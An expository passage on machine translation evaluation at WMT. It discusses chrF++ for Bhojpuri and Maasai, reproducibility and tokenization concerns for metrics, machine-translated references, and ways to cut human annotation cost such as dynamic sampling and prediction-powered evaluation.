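Trained metrics cover only a small share of the world's languages, and a score for any other language may mean little. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the WMT25 organisers replaced all five AutoRank metrics with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. They chose it reluctantly, noting that string-based metrics have often correlated poorly with human judgement.

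In English–Bhojpuri, chrF++ worked well, ordering 128 of 153 pairs of systems (84%) the same way as the human scores. It placed Shy-hunyuan-MT, which people gave 1.7 points out of 100, near the bottom of the systems they rated. The test was easy because the human scores ranged from 1.7 to 94.9, but the trained metrics had failed on an equally wide range in Egyptian Arabic. English–Maasai is not a useful comparison, because even the human translation scored 9.6 and the annotators hardly agreed with one another.

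String-based scores are also easy to repeat and predictable. An empty line gets zero, and so does nearly any translation in a different script from the reference. Zouhar and colleagues therefore recommend using BLEU or chrF alongside COMET to catch broken output.

Evaluations that use language-model judges are harder to repeat, because nobody can rerun one that depended on a commercial model after the company withdraws it. Smaller models that anyone can download may solve this problem. The programme of the 2026 conference, *WMT26*, lists an overview of that year's metrics task subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

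Tokenization, the main cause of incomparable BLEU scores, has also become a concern for trained metrics. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, by Salvin and Hingmire, in the same programme, concerns a bias in scores for Indian languages that comes from how COMET splits text in different scripts.

String-based metrics depend heavily on the reference, however, and WMT changed its references in 2026. Professional agencies translated the 2025 test sets, but WMT announced that any references for the 2026 metrics task would be machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and reviewed. BLEU is likely to favour the system that produced the machine translation behind the reference, an effect that Hassan and colleagues suspected in 2018. Researchers who compute BLEU on the newest test sets will need to know where each reference came from.

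### Making human evaluation cheaper

The 2025 results gave WMT's organisers a reason to stop excluding systems from human evaluation because of low automatic scores. Kocmi (2026) announced this change in March, in *WMT26 General MT shared task*. Larger evaluations are easier to run with simpler software such as Pearmut and with contrastive annotation, which cut the time per segment by about 30% in the English–Japanese trial.

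Organisers can also choose more carefully which translations to rate. In 2025, they kept the half of the test data on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. If ten systems translate a sentence almost identically, ratings of that sentence hardly help to rank them. But the average scores therefore don't describe the whole test set.

WMT planned dynamic sampling for 2026 so that it could include every system on a limited budget. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) covers the same general idea of deciding during the evaluation where further ratings are most useful. If one system trails the rest by 40 points after 50 segments, rating it further wastes money, but two systems one point apart need many more ratings. Researchers who adopt this approach need a suitable significance test, because an ordinary one gives too many false positives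 if they keep checking the results and stop as soon as a gap looks significant.

Another approach combines a few human ratings with many metric scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) calls this prediction-powered evaluation. In its basic form, the method scores all the segments with a metric, collects human ratings for a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the metric:

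estimated gap = metric gap on all segments + (human gap − metric gap) on the rated sample

Suppose a metric scores a new system 4 points above the baseline on 2,000 segments. On 200 randomly chosen segments, the new system leads by 4.5 points on the metric but by only 1.5 in human ratings. The correction is 1.5 − 4.5 = −3, so the estimated lead is 4 − 3 = 1 point. If the developers had tuned the new system to the metric, the correction would, on average, remove the advantage gained from tuning, because people rated output from the same two systems.

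The saving depends on how well the metric predicts human ratings of individual segments. If ρ is the correlation between the human gaps and the metric gaps, and the unrated segments greatly outnumber the rated ones, then with the best scaling of the metric

ratings needed = (1 − ρ²) × ratings needed without the metric

A correlation of 0.7 would save 49% of the ratings, but a correlation of 0.3 would save 9%. COMET-22's rank correlation with human scores for individual segments was between 0.15 and 0.30 in the four translation directions that Zouhar and colleagues tested. Rank correlation is a different measure, but these values suggest that such a metric would save few ratings. A metric can therefore rank whole systems well and still do little to reduce the number of human ratings a paper needs.
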